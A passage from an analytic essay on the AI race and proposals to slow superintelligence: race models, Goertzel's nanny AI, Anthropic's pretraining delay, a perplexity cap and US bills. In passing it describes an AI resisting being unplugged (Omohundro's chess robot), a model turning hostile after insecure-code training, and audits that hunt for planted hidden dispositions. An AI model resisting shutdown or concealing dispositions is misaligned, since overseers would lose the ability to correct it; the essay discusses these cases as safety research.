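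Customers may reward safety too. A commenter on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* objects to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, arguing that a system needs some safety to work in the real world. If the model assumed that a better product made up for half of what a team gives up for safety, the winner would be the team with the highest $c - s/2$, which has the same effect as doubling $\mu$. For five teams with an enmity of 0.8, $\mu = 1$ and no information, the risk would fall from 75 to 50 percent.

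But customers pay only for the kinds of safety they notice. They will complain if a model deletes their files, but they have less reason to if it books them a bullfight, which harms the bull rather than the customer. Commercial pressure is therefore least likely to produce knowledge about protecting beings who can't pay, including most of the sentient beings at risk.

A better argument for continuing is that researchers learn about safety by studying capable systems. They could not have discovered that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it hostile until GPT-4o existed. Capable systems can also do safety research themselves. Whether this helps enough depends on how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research. Suppose that, at last year's pace, superintelligence is 24 months of research away and the knowledge to make it safe is 36 months away. If AI doubles the speed of both,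 they arrive after 12 and 18 months, and delaying superintelligence by six months would be enough. If AI doubles only the speed of capability research, the safety knowledge arrives two years after superintelligence.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

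### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the danger is a reason for the United States to race, because a country with a healthy lead could use part of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment. The model of Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. In the worked example, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 would let the leader raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.5. But if both sides speed up to gain a lead, the gap may stay the same while both have less time.

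Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner assumes China wouldn't attack first and the American government would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign of that intention in the Trump administration, which has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance".

Aschenbrenner's argument also suggests that slowing down would be dangerous, because someone less careful would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds this objection weaker than many people think. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would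 have six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would probably shrink their lead but not eliminate it.

The slipstream argument works for delays of months. If developers need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, even a 14-month lead is too short, and someone also has to slow down the other side.

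### Goertzel's nanny AI

Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed using an AI to slow the development of superintelligence. The AI would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a vast number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its work, and help to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death. It would avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. People would use the time to work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considered a nanny that would postpone superintelligence forever.

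He argued mainly that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent. The nanny would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence, so its designers wouldn't have to guarantee how it would behave after rewriting itself a million times.

Anissimov rightly objected to Goertzel's confidence that he could design a nanny that worked properly. A machine as far above us as we are above apes is already a superintelligence, so its designers would need to solve much of the problem before the nanny could give them time to solve it. The nanny would have to predict what billions of people would think to know what a strong majority would oppose. If it took its instructions literally, it could also abolish involuntary death by persuading everyone to die voluntarily. It was supposed to abolish disease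 and death only in humans, and none of the goals Goertzel listed mentions the suffering of animals.

Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the AI nanny's goals exactly. He added a goal of listening to thoughtful people who believed the nanny had misunderstood its instructions, but conceded that it might misunderstand that goal too. He dismissed Omohundro's argument about self-protection because he thought it applied to AIs competing with equals, and the nanny would have no equals. But Omohundro's chess robot would have a reason to stop the engineer from unplugging it even if it had no rivals.

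Goertzel was probably right that a nanny AI requires less knowledge than an AI with no limits on its growth. But a mistake in the nanny's goals could last for 200 years or longer. He also said that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate to set it up, or a single party would have to do it without everyone else's permission. The second possibility would give countries a new reason to race.

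### Nine ways to improve the odds

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), by Goertzel and Joel Pitt, has the more modest aim of making a friendly AI more likely, because they thought nobody could guarantee one. They would design AI to learn ethics through feeling and habit as well as reasoning, and teach it in stages, as parents teach children. They would give it a stable hierarchy of goals and keep people closely involved while it first improved itself. They also recommended connecting it to the internet's many users, helping people with opposing values agree on what to teach it, and building a community of AIs that could correct one another. They wanted AI and the theory of AI ethics to advance together, and sooner rather than later.

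They pointed out one of the weaknesses themselves, that a community of AIs can't correct a member that suddenly becomes far more powerful than the rest. They also advised careful developers to hurry and finish before others could succeed by brute force, but training with enormous amounts of data and computing power is roughly how companies built today's strongest systems. Hurrying now would mostly speed up the companies already in the race. Their advice to keep early self-improvement slow holds up much better today, and the letter that AI company employees signed in July is about the same stage of development.

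Goertzel and Pitt also argued that governments wouldn't ban advanced AI, and that trying might be worse than doing nothing. If some countries obeyed a ban and others broke it, the first superintelligence would be more likely to come from a country that didn't care about ethics. They also couldn't see how a law would separate dangerous systems from useful ones such as search engines.

### An international halt

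Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) call for such a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want an international agreement to put powerful AI chips under supervision. The limit on unsupervised chips could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI methods, and they think governments should be prepared to destroy a data centre that violates the agreement.

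Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that a secret AI project would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. This is less true for now, because training the strongest models takes huge data centres full of specialized chips. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run. Limits on chips will therefore delay superintelligence only while algorithms remain inefficient, which helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict research as well. The agreement's limits on research would be much harder to enforce than its limits on chips, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper.

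The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has proposed a shorter stop. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes its "Plan A", in which the United States and China would jointly pause the most advanced AI research for a couple of years and check that nobody is cheating. The group expects existing AI to keep the economy growing quickly during the pause. Semafor says the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" because it needs world leaders to set politics and self-interest aside.

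Recent events partly support Semafor's doubts. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, first among companies in democratic countries and eventually including China. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump rejected the idea. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

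### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's limits

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. He called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. The company is still running smaller experiments.

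Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the AI Futures Project modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is plausible, since Anthropic has postponed one stage of one model while its other research continues, and its rivals haven't stopped. But the estimate measures only time. If the engineers who changed jobs learn something useful about alignment, the delay could reduce the knowledge gap by more than three days' worth. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei saying that the time is also for protecting the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief would need to copy it. Better security may keep the model away from a less careful developer, but developers won't learn from it how to make the model care about people.

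Outsiders also have to take Anthropic's word for the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The same applies to its new rule of waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

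Amodei still rejects a full pause. He says authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be made safe. Anthropic would stop, he says, if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. If China refused and was determined to race, he would go ahead as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much developers still have to learn. A short delay could be enough if the missing knowledge is a few months away, but no company can wait ten years for it on its own.

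On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on flexible limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the $i$-th word of a text with $N$ words, its perplexity is

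$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. This ties the limit to the missing knowledge, unlike a delay of a fixed number of weeks.

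Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help, but less than other proposals, because developers could cheat. They suggest a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If one word in a hundred contained a Z, and the model gave each of those words a probability of $10^{-30}$ and every other word 1/10, its perplexity would be about 19.5 instead of 10. The model would appear well within the limit but be almost as capable. Pachocki himself acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come after pretraining.

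### Bills before the US Congress

Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that voluntary measures aren't enough. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with the same access as employees, and to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that it will effectively constrain companies, because a company can write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little.

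In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan are more cautious about slowing AI because doing so could also delay new medicines and other benefits. They recommend policies that would let the government slow AI research later if it had to, but would do little harm if the dangers turned out to be exaggerated.

Members of Congress have proposed several measures, none of which is law. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz complained that it didn't require companies to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level and permanently overrode state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but still sets no binding federal safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released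 an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

These measures could narrow the gap between what developers know and what they do, but two of them may come too late. A model can do harm inside a company before its release is approved, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not come into force for 18 months. None of the three would bind developers in other countries, though they might make it easier for the United States to offer China a deal that both sides could check.

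### Signs that the gap is closing or widening

Developers who understood their systems could predict what a new one would do. Before training a model, a company could give outside testers its forecasts of how the model would behave in situations the testers had kept secret. If the forecasts became more accurate as models became more capable, developers' understanding would be catching up with their systems. It would be falling behind if serious surprises became more common even as companies spent more on safety.

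Researchers could also measure how long it takes to find a planted flaw. One team would train a model to have a hidden disposition, such as ignoring harm to animals whenever nobody asks about them, and another team would try to discover what was wrong. If a new generation of models appeared every four months, auditors who needed two months could keep up, but auditors who needed six would finish after the company had already replaced the model.

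Safety research needs an estimate like METR's for capabilities. Evaluators could measure how much AI speeds up finding and fixing flaws that nobody has described in advance, rather than failures they already have a score for. If AI sped up this work as much as it speeds up capability research, there would be a good case for learning by building. Otherwise, each improvement in AI tools would widen the gap between capability and safety research.

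How companies respond to a bad result would be evidence about the race itself. If Anthropic's safety work fell short in January and Anthropic extended the delay while its rivals kept going, that would show that a leading developer can wait. If companies instead loosened their standards whenever a model failed to meet them, competition would be having the feared effect, even if knowledge was growing. Evaluators inside the companies could report which happened, but Mowshowitz says they have not received all the access the companies promised.

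Good safety methods also have to spread between developers. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think countries have the same reason to share solutions to alignment, since nobody gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Nobody can be sure who will build the first superintelligence, so it would be worth recording how long each safety method takes to get from the company that invents it to the least careful company that could still win the race.
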